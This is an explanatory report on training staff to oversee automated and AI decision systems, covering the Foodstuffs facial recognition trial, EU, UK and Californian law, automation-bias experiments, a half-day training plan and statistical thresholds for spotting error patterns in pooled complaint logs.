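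This is true but incomplete. The two-person check existed to catch false matches, but in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, the critic Mary Sagen quotes the full inquiry report, in which the Commissioner named the failure to check for low-quality watchlist photos as one of four factors behind a serious misidentification. An employee comparing a shopper with a blurred photo cannot easily tell whether the match is false, and blaming "human error" makes it easy to overlook whoever approved the photo.

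Sagen also reports that the check failed in up to 13 cases, and that in another 104 the shops' notes were too unclear to establish what had happened. Sagen's total of 117 potential failures is a worst case, since a vague note is not evidence of a wrongful approach. Still, because of poor record-keeping, the co-operative cannot rule out that the true number is several times 13.

After misidentification harmed two people, Foodstuffs changed the alert threshold, the standard for photos, the rules for checking alerts and the training. Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* quotes the inquiry's finding that no further harmful incidents followed. This is encouraging, but with only two incidents beforehand it could be luck, and nobody can separate the effect of the training from that of the other changes.

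Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) sets out the current procedures. Employees get access to the system only after completing their training. They act on a match only if two of them find the images "reasonably identical". The match threshold is now 93%. Each shop keeps its own watchlist, so one bad photo cannot set off alerts across the country as it did at Rite Aid. The shops review their lists quarterly, rather than monthly as in the Rite Aid order, and delete entries that have produced too many false matches.

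Two gaps remain. The system deletes the image behind each alert at midnight, for good privacy reasons, and the co-operative keeps only a written record. An investigator who suspects a pattern a month later may therefore have no pictures to compare, unless the shop's ordinary security footage still exists. The second gap concerns bias. The Commissioner could not be fully confident that the software works equally well for Māori and Pacific people, because its developers had not trained it on New Zealand's population. Biometric Update relays Consumer NZ's complaint that the trial did not record the ethnicity of the people it misidentified. An error profile based on the trial would therefore lack the information staff most need.

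### The law in December 2026

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, one of three relevant articles, took effect in February 2025. It requires organisations that supply or use AI to take measures to give their staff a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but does not prescribe a course or exam. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on governments to encourage literacy, so employers should check the amended text before relying on the original wording.

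Articles 14 and 26 apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that score people's creditworthiness or decide who gets public benefits. Article 14 is mainly addressed to suppliers, who must design such a system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. For some uses of facial recognition, it also requires two competent people to confirm a match, much as Foodstuffs does. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not mention time, though "support" could be read to include it.

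Both articles were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and benefits, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, a bank has about a year left to prepare. The Act largely excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably would not cover a European equivalent of Horizon or the Australian benefit cancellations.

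UK law on automated decisions covers software that follows fixed rules as well as AI. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations have had more freedom to make significant decisions about people by software alone, with tighter limits where sensitive data such as health records are involved. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as fully automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". The Act doesn't require training for reviewers, but under European guidance on the earlier rules, a reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, so an employee who can only read out the result would not qualify.

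California's regulations are the most concrete. They cover decisions about lending and other financial services, housing, education, jobs and healthcare, but probably not a $195 damage charge on a hire car. They apply to software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and businesses already using it must comply by 1 January 2027. To show that a person was really involved, a business needs someone who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

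Under the British and Californian definitions, a firm that can show meaningful human involvement escapes many of the duties that come with automated decisions, so it has an incentive to describe its staff as real decision-makers. Their training certificates may then help the firm's legal defence more than they help customers. None of these laws would have much effect if a firm gave the job to people without the experience to do it, as HMRC did in its Child Benefit checks.

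### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee these algorithms. Green argues that people are generally bad at such oversight. They defer to wrong outputs and override right ones, and neither explanations nor warnings reliably fix this. Requiring oversight can therefore make things worse, because an agency can cite the human reviewer as a safeguard to justify using a system it could not otherwise defend, and the reviewer takes the blame when something goes wrong. Green would instead require the agency to produce evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and to submit its case for public review before using the system.

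Much of this is hard to dispute. Participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues missed most of the errors they could spot only by understanding the rules, and the Rite Aid alerts show that having a human in the process can achieve little.

But Rite Aid's employees lacked nearly everything on the list at the start of this section, so their failures are weak evidence of what well-equipped staff can do. The Foodstuffs employees had training and clear instructions, and they declined to confirm 534 alerts. If they had acted on all of them, they might have confronted several hundred more innocent shoppers. Green also mostly overlooks the value of what frontline staff report. Even if they miss many errors in single cases, the ones they report can reveal a shared cause, and the institutions that Green wants to strengthen need someone to supply that information. Thirty "Bad Match" entries about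 the same photo should have been enough to get it removed, even though a single entry from Los Angeles would have been little reason to do so.

This reply supports giving staff the means to question decisions, but not installing a doubtful system on the grounds that staff can question it. The evaluator of the Foodstuffs trial, whom Sagen quotes, thought facial recognition had most likely increased the chance of staff wrongly approaching someone, because they were approaching more people. The same evaluator estimated that it reduced serious harm by 16%. The two-person check made the system safer, but shoppers may still have faced more false accusations than they would have without the system.

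## Designing the training: what to teach and how

Staff who can see the reasons for a decision and pause it still need to know which decisions to pause. Four common ways to teach this are warning people that the software makes mistakes, letting them practise on cases where it fails, giving them worked examples with feedback, and telling them where it tends to go wrong. The main experiments on these methods used students and online volunteers, who judged one case at a time. The results are a fair guide to making people doubt a wrong decision, but the researchers did not test whether anyone noticed the same fault affecting several customers.

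### Warnings and practice on failures

The cheapest option is a general warning, usually a slide telling staff that the software can be wrong and that they should always check. This may make people more willing to check, but it doesn't tell them where to look, and a call handler with 50 calls a day can't check everything. Guessing where to look is especially hard with language models, because tasks that seem easy to people can be hard for the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes leading systems that answer expert-level questions but struggle to count the objects in an image.

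Practising on failures gives people a more vivid reason to check, because they have already been misled by the software once. In a classic study, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised the alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. Students could check the aid against tank levels and flow rates with a few extra clicks.

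The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should check it. Half the students trained with an aid that missed two of the ten faults, and received feedback on which faults they had caught. The other half trained with an aid that worked perfectly.

In the test, the aid worked correctly on nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% (about eight people) failed to notice in time, against 18% (about two people) of those who had practised. The groups were very small. When the aid missed another fault later, the failure rates were similar (22% and 18%), presumably because the warned students had learned from the first miss what the others had learned from practice.

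The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. Practice had taught students to watch for faults the aid missed, but it had not made them doubt the aid's diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, in which students who had practised on wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system any more closely when the aid reported no fault.

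Benefits software can wrongly stop a payment, or it can keep paying the old rate after a family has reported a new baby. If staff practise only on wrongful stoppages, they will probably get no better at spotting underpayments.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (*Misuse of automation*, 2010) used a similar simulation with 88 engineering students and again warned everyone. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave everyone a wrong diagnosis at the end, 4.5% of this half accepted it, compared with 20.4% of the other half. Among students who worked for two hours, those given the early wrong diagnosis also checked more of the relevant readings throughout (97% against 92%). The researchers did not bring the students back a month later, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts.

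Eleven students accepted the final wrong diagnosis, and five of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Four of those five seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. A trainer who only checks that staff opened the file would miss this. Asking staff to say what they found is probably better, for example, "The travel record has no return date, but the school saw the child on Monday."

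Every group in both experiments heard a warning, so the results show what practice adds to a warning but not whether the warning itself helped. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review that Manzey co-wrote, is much more pessimistic, concluding that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The findings conflict less than they appear to, because practice in the Berlin experiments reduced errors without eliminating them, and only for the kind of failure that students had practised on. But the students were new to the system, and the habits of a caseworker with ten years' experience may be harder to change.

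Practice on failures might also teach people to reject the software altogether. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, with one, three or five failures. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents among people who had seen one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

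Some of that drop is reasonable, because a less reliable tool is worth less. Under these rules, a tool that works nine times in ten is worth 45 cents, and one that works half the time is worth 25 cents. Participants also had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have expected to do worse than the demonstration. Still, those who had seen nine successes and one failure bid well below the 45 cents that record would justify.

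Practice sets need to contain more wrong decisions than staff would normally see. If the software gets 0.5% of decisions wrong, a random set of 40 cases will usually contain no errors. The trainer therefore has to add some, and should tell staff this and give them the real error rate. Otherwise, if a third of the practice cases contain errors, staff may believe that a third of real decisions do too.

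### Worked examples with feedback

In a worked example, someone tries a case, learns the right answer, and then looks at similar cases to see how far the lesson extends. This is meant to help them recognise later cases by their resemblance to the examples.

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tested this with 150 online workers. Participants could answer questions about Wikipedia passages themselves or hand them to a simulated AI, designed to be always right on some topics and always wrong on others. The researchers compared the task to customer service work.

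One group of 50 first worked through nine examples. For each, they answered the question, saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and looked at two contrasting examples that marked where the AI's reliability changed. They then wrote a rule in their own words about when to use the AI. A comparison group of 50 skipped the lessons but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, which gave them an advantage. (The remaining 50 tried another teaching method, which did no better.)

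Overall, the lessons made no clear difference. On a measure of how closely an answer's wording matched the correct answer, the taught group scored 58.2 out of 100 and the comparison group 57.6. The taught group did better on questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6) but worse on those they handed to the AI (50.7 against 57.8). They seem to have learned when to trust themselves, but not when to distrust the AI.

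About half of the taught group wrote rules that accurately described the AI's weak topics. They scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for those whose rules were wrong. The rules may not explain all of this difference, because people who write good rules may also be better at answering questions. But since about half of the group had the wrong rule even after nine carefully chosen examples, it seems risky to let staff work out the software's weaknesses for themselves.

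### Teaching failure patterns

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues took the next step, writing the rules for people, in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). They first recorded how people performed a task on their own and when those people chose to use the AI's answer. An algorithm then searched for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model described each group in plain English, and each description became a lesson.

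Each lesson began with a case from the group. The participant tried it with the AI's answer on screen and then found out whether they and the AI had been right. Next they saw the general rule, such as when to ignore the AI, along with more cases and the success rates of people and the AI on similar cases. At the end, they repeated every lesson whose case they had got wrong.

The first task was to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs, with about 50 people in each group. Participants who used the AI without lessons were right 77.2% of the time, and those who had lessons were right 82.6% of the time. A third group practised with feedback but was not taught the general rules, and its practice cases were picked by a different method. It scored 80.4%, which was not clearly better than the group without lessons or clearly worse than the group with them, so it is uncertain how much the rules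 themselves contributed.

The second task used exam-style multiple-choice questions and the language model GPT-3.5. The lessons had no effect on this task, with participants right 75.0% of the time without them and 74.4% with them. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because the model had far more knowledge than the participants, who got only 53% right without it, and because its written explanations often showed that its answer was uncertain.

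They also tried showing advice beside each question on whether to use or ignore the AI, with no lessons beforehand. Accuracy on the exam questions fell to 69.8%, and each question took about six seconds longer. The fall could be due to chance, but the result doesn't support replacing a course with pop-up advice. Both AI systems are long out of date, so the studies are useful today for what they show about teaching methods.

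### Choosing which patterns to teach

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* why the lessons had failed with a language model. One possibility was that the model's errors were too scattered to form patterns worth teaching. To check this, they defined two measures.

Coverage is the share of all the system's errors that fall within a pattern:

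coverage = wrong decisions in the pattern ÷ all wrong decisions

The error ratio compares wrong and correct decisions within the pattern:

error ratio = wrong decisions in the pattern ÷ correct decisions in the pattern

The error ratio is easy to confuse with the error rate. If one decision in three is wrong, the error rate is 33% but the error ratio is 0.5, because there is one wrong decision for every two correct ones.

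Both measures are needed, because a vague pattern such as "complicated cases" can cover many errors but also a great many correct decisions. The monthly figures below, from the firm with 20,000 decisions a month, show this trade-off after the fault began.

| Pattern | Wrong | Correct | Coverage | Error ratio | Decisions to check per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected group | 40 | 360 | 29% | 0.11 | 10 |
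| All other customers | 98 | 19,502 | 71% | 0.005 | 200 |
| Every decision | 138 | 19,862 | 100% | 0.007 | 145 |

Checking every decision would cover all the errors, but it is impractical because staff would have to examine 145 decisions to find one mistake. If they instead learn which group is affected and check only that group's decisions, they cover 29% of the errors and examine ten decisions per mistake, assuming they recognise a mistake when they see one.

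Stringham and colleagues treated a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5. The affected group's ratio is only 0.11, so a firm that copied this cut-off would leave the fault out of its course, even though the group's ratio is 22 times that of other customers. The researchers say the right cut-off depends on the stakes, and a very accurate system may need a low one. For customer decisions, it probably makes more sense to compare a group with everyone else and ask whether the firm can manage the extra checking.

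The error ratio should also affect how a trainer words the lesson. The lessons in this research told people to use or avoid the AI for a type of question. An employee who rejected every decision in the affected group would be wrong nine times out of ten. Trainers should therefore tell staff to check those decisions more carefully, not to reject them all.

These calculations require a set of decisions that someone has checked properly. If a firm counts only complaints, a group that rarely complains will seem to have few errors. Training also can't cover faults that have only just appeared. The Berlin results give little reason to expect that practising on known faults will help staff spot new kinds, so trainers should tell staff that the list of faults is incomplete.

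Stringham and colleagues found patterns worth teaching, so a lack of patterns did not explain the earlier failure. In the health questions from the 2023 exam set, two subjects met the cut-off and accounted for 36.7% of GPT-3.5's errors. In a set of 4,900 school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five such patterns covering 37.6% of its errors, while the newer GPT-4o had one covering 11.2%.

The descriptions of the patterns were a more likely cause. The researchers scored how well automatically written descriptions matched known weaknesses, from 1 for no match to 5 for a perfect one. The 2023 method never averaged above 3.25, whereas showing GPT-4o the wrong answers and asking what they had in common came close to 4. One description from the 2023 method, for errors in abstract algebra, referred to "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which would not help anyone decide what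 to check. A benefits office could use a language model to draft its descriptions, but someone who knows the cases should rewrite them.

The researchers also questioned how the earlier study had measured success. A participant might learn that the AI is bad at algebra but still get an algebra question wrong because they are bad at algebra too. Team accuracy would not reflect what they had learned. Stringham and colleagues instead asked people to predict whether the AI would fail. This suits frontline work better, since a call handler who suspects a wrong refusal can flag it without working out the correct decision.

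Twenty participants looked at 20 exam questions and said for each whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They were then taught the descriptions from the 2023 study and asked about the same questions again. Eighteen of them did better the second time, and the average score rose by almost nine tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.88). People without graduate training in computer science gained more than those with it (0.20 against 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1), which is encouraging for courses aimed at ordinary staff.

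The study had no control group, so nobody knows how much people would have improved simply from seeing the questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology from the researchers' own network, and their friends. In an earlier pilot with six online workers, the researchers trusted only two to have understood the task. The researchers also appear to have marked answers by how well they matched the guidance just taught, so a high score shows that people applied the lesson, not necessarily that they could foresee a real error.

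The results by subject are the most useful for course design. Accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.87 on general factual questions and from 0.60 to 0.92 on elementary maths, but fell from 0.64 to 0.12 on moral scenarios. The lessons had said that the AI did well on sociology, and participants seem to have assumed that moral questions were similar. They predicted failure on these questions 16 times before the lessons and only three times afterwards. Accuracy also fell on machine learning, from 0.50 to 0.08, perhaps because participants applied a lesson about maths to it.

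Staff could easily apply a lesson about one error too broadly. Suppose a benefits office learns that its travel records often omit return journeys by ferry. If the trainer says that "travel records are unreliable", staff will start to doubt accurate records of flights. A better lesson would be, "If someone left by ferry and the record shows no return, look for evidence that they came back. Flight records are usually complete." Staff should then practise on both ferry and flight records.

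### Accepting correct decisions

A course can make staff less likely to follow wrong advice from software without making them more likely to accept correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, 236 West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than 702 members of the public (3.9% of trials against 9.0%), but they rejected correct advice about as often (44.4% against 45.1%).

These percentages are shares of all trials, including those where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, based on the researchers' statistical model. The pattern is the same, but these rates are about twice as high as the headline figures.

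The two groups differed in more than their training and choice of career. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also better at the task of identifying aircraft, scoring 77% in practice rounds against the public's 52%. The gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, but the study included no comparison group of similar people without the training.

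The cadets did respond to information about reliability. Some trials described the adviser, human or AI, as thoroughly tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials with a well-tested adviser and 4.6% with one still in testing. The public changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both (11.7% and 11.4%). This might mean an error profile is more useful to staff who have learned what testing involves, but that is a guess.

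Training can also help people accept an AI's answer when it is right. In the traffic light experiment, people who had lessons chose the AI's answer 25.5% of the time, up from 16.5% without lessons, and their accuracy rose. The lessons covered when to rely on the AI as well as when to ignore it. Courses on automation bias tend to leave out when to rely on it. If a bank's staff learn only to doubt refusals, they may help customers borrow money they can't repay.

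### A half-day session

The plan below is for eight to twelve people in a benefits office whose software stops payments when travel records suggest that a family has moved abroad. The software uses data matching, not AI, but a bank could use the same plan for a credit model by changing the cases. Every case should be a real past decision with the names removed, or a realistic copy, and someone must have confirmed the right answer.

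| Time | What happens | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:20 | The trainer explains which records the software uses, how often it is wrong, and the current legal rule | Judgement. Mozannar and colleagues gave all participants similar facts about the AI, so they could not measure the effect |
| 0:20–1:15 | Staff judge ten cases alone, with feedback after each | Evidence from the Berlin experiments, though with students and a simulated spacecraft |
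| 1:15–1:50 | The trainer teaches three failure patterns and one area where the software is reliable | Mixed evidence: a gain on photographs, none with GPT-3.5, and better predictions in a small study without a control group |
| 2:05–3:00 | Staff judge ten new cases, then repeat the lessons they missed | The repetition was part of the 2023 lessons, but nobody tested it separately |
| 3:00–3:30 | Staff practise pausing a payment and reporting a suspected fault on the real system | Judgement |
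| 3:30–4:00 | Staff judge eight more new cases without help, then discuss them | Judgement |

The order of the first ten cases matters. The session opens with two correct decisions, so staff see what normal looks like. In the third case, the software has stopped a family's payment because ferry records show them leaving but not returning, but the file contains a school letter dated after the trip. This failure comes early because in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, a single early failure was enough to change behaviour. The fourth case looks almost identical, but the school letter predates the trip and the family really has moved. Staff who have just learned to distrust ferry records will be tempted to overturn this correct decision.

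The fifth, eighth and tenth decisions are correct, although the claimant in the eighth is angry and persuasive. In the sixth, a clerk mistyped a date of birth and the software matched the claimant to a stranger, which is an isolated mistake. The seventh has no alert, because the software has failed to raise a payment after a new baby. In the ninth, the software has followed an office manual that predates a change in the law. Staff cannot spot this error without knowing the current rule, so they should have it on one page in front of them.

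Four of the ten decisions are therefore wrong. The trainer should say beforehand that the set contains far more errors than real work does, without giving the number.

For each case, staff write "accept", "doubt" or "can't tell", and the fact that settled it, before anyone speaks. Otherwise, they will follow the most senior person's answer. The trainer then gives the right answer and points to the evidence for it in the file. Doubting a correct decision and accepting a wrong one both count as mistakes. "Can't tell" is a good answer when the file lacks the evidence, and staff should say what they would ask for.

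The cases after the break should mix the taught patterns with near misses and with decisions that fit no pattern. When no pattern applied, participants in the study by Stringham and colleagues recognised this only 63% of the time, so staff need specific practice at it. The final eight cases must also be new, because a score on repeated cases partly measures memory.

A shorter refresher, perhaps 45 minutes, should follow each significant software update. None of these experiments tested a refresher, so the length and timing are a matter of judgement. There is better evidence that one is needed, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had different numbers of failure patterns on the same maths problems. Before the session, someone should run the old practice cases through the new version. If the update has fixed the ferry records, the trainer should tell staff and drop that lesson, or they will keep doubting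 decisions that are now correct. The refresher also needs at least one new case for each function the update changed.

Often nobody yet knows where the new version fails. The trainer should admit this and ask staff to report anything odd for the first few weeks, including things they would normally ignore.

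## Deciding whether a case is part of a pattern

Suppose an energy supplier takes £150 off the winter bills of customers on certain benefits. Its software finds them by matching customer records against a government list, which is data matching and involves no AI. Mrs O'Brien rings to say that she gets one of the benefits but not the discount. The call handler can probably sort this out for her. To work out whether other customers have the same problem, the handler starts with three questions about her case:

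1. Is the outcome wrong?
2. Which input or rule produced it?
3. Who else would meet the same input or rule?

If the answers reveal a shared cause, one case is enough to report. If they don't, someone has to count similar cases.

### The questions for one case

Mrs O'Brien's award letter shows that she was on the benefit on the qualifying date, so the outcome is wrong. Staff need to know the current rule to judge this, as the Australian cancellations showed. It is harder to judge whether an outcome is wrong when it comes from a predictive model, because nobody can show that a refused borrower would have repaid the loan. The employee can still check whether the facts the model used were true.

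Next, the handler looks at what the software searched for. If it searched for "O'Brien" and the government list has "OBRIEN", the apostrophe is the most likely cause of the error. If the supplier keeps a test copy of the software, someone can remove the apostrophe and run the match again. They can test a predictive model the same way, by changing one input and seeing whether the decision changes. Testing a language model takes several attempts, because it may answer the same question differently each time, as New York's chatbot did.

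Staff can approach the third question by finishing the sentence "This will happen to anyone who..." without mentioning the customer. In this case, the ending might be "has an apostrophe in their surname". The table shows how the answer depends on what is on the screen.

| What the handler sees | Likely cause | Who else it affects | What to do beyond helping Mrs O'Brien |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier has "O'Brien", the list has "OBRIEN" | The software treats the two spellings as different names | Anyone with an apostrophe in their surname | Report it now |
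| The supplier has "O'Brine" | Someone mistyped the name | Probably nobody | Correct the spelling |
| Name, address and date of birth all agree, but the result is "no match" | Unknown | Unknown | Log it, so that someone can count similar cases |

In the first row, a second complaint from a Mr D'Souza would add very little, because the handler can already see how the software is likely to treat him. Waiting for his call would leave him without the discount. This also holds for AI when the fault is in the input data. If a credit model receives a zero whenever the income field is blank, it will give the wrong result for everyone whose field is blank, however complicated the rest of the model is.

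The handler may be wrong about the cause. Perhaps the government list was a month out of date and the apostrophe made no difference. A wrong guess is fine as long as the handler writes "I think it's the apostrophe" in the note and includes both spellings, because an engineer can test the guess in a few minutes.

### How well staff catch wrong outcomes

The procedure depends on staff noticing that an outcome is wrong. Some of the best evidence that they can do this comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they also saw a risk score from 1 to 20, which a predictive AI model calculated from county records. Some scores were wrong, largely because the database queries that supplied the model's data returned zeros where there should have been information about the family.

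*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers had seen with recalculated ones. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. The visits that followed suggest the workers had good reasons, as social workers accepted for services more than half of the investigated cases whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

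Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Above a certain level of risk, they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They investigated 66% of all the cases with this flag and 57% of the cases that had it by mistake. They did treat the mistaken flags differently, but more than half of them still led to an investigation. (Some of those families may have needed one anyway.)

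These workers had advantages that many call handlers lack. They heard the call themselves, could still find the correct information in the county's records, and had learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well.

The study measured decisions about single cases, so it does not show that anyone recognised the fault behind the scores. A worker who thought a score looked too low could investigate the family and take the next call. That is good for the child, but it leaves no record of suspected errors to count. If the screen had shown "previous reports: 0" next to a file listing six, a worker could have reported the fault from that one case. De-Arteaga and colleagues think displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, though they suggest workers might also have trusted the summary and stopped reading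 the file.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in Colorado that offers more indirect support. The experiment covered 4,681 children from families reported to child protection. Teams of about five workers decided which families to investigate, and they could see a similar risk score for a random selection of those families. Injury-related hospital admissions were 21% lower among children whose scores were available. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068), but a fall in a broader index of harm narrowly met it (p = 0.046).

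The teams did not achieve this by investigating more of the high-scoring children. With the score available, they were slightly more likely to note things like siblings and custody, and investigators found injuries more often in the children they visited. The score summarised a family's history but left out the current allegation, so the workers always had information that the model lacked. They had also trained on examples where the score alone would mislead them, such as a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse. Grimon and Mills did not plant any wrong scores, so they did not test whether staff catch errors. Their results do suggest that people add most when they have information the software lacks.

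Green notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that judges across the United States regularly depart from algorithmic advice, but typically in ways that make things worse. Staff may also doubt the software more readily for some customers than for others. In experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They were no more inclined to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A repeat with Dutch civil servants did not find this effect of ethnicity, but it took place soon after a scandal over discriminatory childcare benefit checks, which may have put them on their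 guard.

Selective adherence would distort any count of suspected errors. If staff readily believe that customers from a certain group have committed fraud, they will log fewer doubts about wrongful fraud flags in that group, and the group will seem unaffected. It therefore makes sense for staff to record every customer dispute, even when they think the decision is right. If staff side with customers in one dispute in four overall but only one in ten for a particular group, someone else should reread a sample of that group's cases. The difference may have a harmless explanation, but checking takes little effort.

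### Why one employee rarely sees two cases

Suppose the energy supplier makes 20,000 decisions a month, and the affected group is customers who have just moved home. Of the 400 decisions a month about these customers, 40 are now wrong instead of 2. Staff see no explanation on the screen, so they can't tell the cause from any single case.

Of the 40 wrongly treated customers, 10 ring up and the rest never make contact. The phone system sends each caller to one of 100 call handlers at random. To find the chance that any handler hears from two of them, it is easiest to work out the chance that nobody does. The first caller can reach any handler, the second has to reach one of the other 99, the third one of the remaining 98, and so on:

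99/100 × 98/100 × 97/100 × ... × 91/100 ≈ 0.63

There is a 37% chance that at least one handler gets two or more of the ten calls, but only about a 0.4% chance for any particular handler. Even a handler who gets two may get them weeks apart. Someone who takes 50 calls a day takes about 1,000 a month, and may not remember that an earlier caller had also just moved.

Better training in spotting patterns will not change these odds, because almost every handler has one odd case or none. The pattern can be seen only when someone puts the cases together. A single log that everyone writes to would contain all ten. Assuming a quarter of the group's wrongly treated customers rang, the log would have gained one such case every two months before the fault. Ten in a month is 20 times that rate.

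Collecting reports in one place achieves little if nobody analyses them together. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) contrasts two American databases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaints database is designed mainly to resolve individual complaints, and the paper identifies no further enforcement action or legislation that has come from it. Officials monitor the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) specifically for harms that appear across many reports. Many firms' complaint systems are probably closer to the Bureau's database, because their managers measure how quickly staff close each case.

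The log should also have fields for the decision, the date and the reason the software gave, with a free-text box for anything unusual about the customer's situation. The box is needed because a firm can't anticipate every relevant circumstance. If staff have nowhere to record that a customer recently moved home, for example, nobody can sort the log by that detail.

### How many cases should raise an alarm

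In a pooled log with enough categories, three similar cases will sometimes land in the same month by chance. The firm has to decide how many similar cases should trigger an investigation. The number should be low enough to catch real faults but high enough that staff are not always investigating coincidences.

The Poisson distribution gives the chance of a particular count when events happen independently and the average is known. If the average is λ, the chance of exactly k events is:

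P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! means k multiplied by every whole number below it. For customers who have just moved, λ is 0.5 when there is no fault, which gives:

- no cases: 0.607
- one case: 0.303
- two cases: 0.076

These add up to 0.986, so the chance of three or more is about 0.014. A rule of "three or more in a month" would rarely raise a false alarm for this group. But the firm doesn't know in advance which group to watch. Suppose it sorts its cases in four ways (by region, tariff, type of decision and recent change in the customer's life), with 50 categories in each. If all 200 categories have the same average of 0.5, the rule will produce 200 × 0.014, or about three, false alarms a month.

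The next table compares this rule with stricter and looser ones. It also includes a smaller fault, which would raise the category's average to three cases a month.

| Cases needed for an alarm | Chance of a false alarm in one category | False alarms a month across 200 categories | Chance of catching the fault (average of 10 cases) | Chance of catching a smaller fault (average of 3 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
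| 2 | 9.0% | 18 | 99.9% | 80% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 2.9 | 99.7% | 58% |
| 4 | 0.18% | 0.35 | 99.0% | 35% |
| 5 | 0.017% | 0.03 | 97% | 18% |

The choice of rule makes little difference for the larger fault, but a rule of five would miss the smaller one in most months. If one fault of the larger size began every month, about one alarm in four would be real under the rule of three, and about three in four under the rule of four. Analysts should know the figure for their own rule, because people who expect every alarm to be real will soon stop trusting a system whose alarms are mostly false.

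The more serious the harm, the fewer cases it should take to raise an alarm. Suppose ten of the 200 categories concern customers whose heating the software has cut off. If a single case raises the alarm in those ten, they will produce about four false alarms a month. An analyst would spend about eight hours checking them, at two hours each, which seems worthwhile to find a fault that leaves families without heating. Applying the same rule to all 200 categories would produce about 79 false alarms a month and take 158 hours to check, roughly a full-time job. The firm could keep the threshold at three cases for most decisions and raise it to four or five where the worst outcome is a duplicate letter.

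How easily the firm can undo the harm matters as well as how bad it is. A wrong charge of £200 that the firm refunds within a week is a nuisance to someone with savings, but it may cause someone without savings to miss a rent payment, and the refund won't reverse an eviction if one follows. So it may be worth setting a lower threshold for treating cases as a pattern when the firm already knows the customers are short of money, whatever the type of decision.

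The number of cases that triggers an alarm also has to suit what staff log. The figures above count only cases in which the customer had received a wrong decision. Suppose the firm logged every dispute without checking it, and 1% of customers with correct decisions also complained. That would add about four cases a month to each category, and the rule of three would raise a false alarm in 83% of months with no fault. To get back to a false alarm rate of about 1.7%, the firm would have to wait for ten cases. It would then catch the larger fault in about 87% of months, down from 99.7%, and the smaller one in only about 17%, down from 58%. A call handler who takes a minute to ask whether the outcome is wrong therefore makes the system more sensitive, even if the handler never sees a second case. In practice staff will misjudge some cases, so the results from a real log would fall somewhere between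 these two sets of figures.

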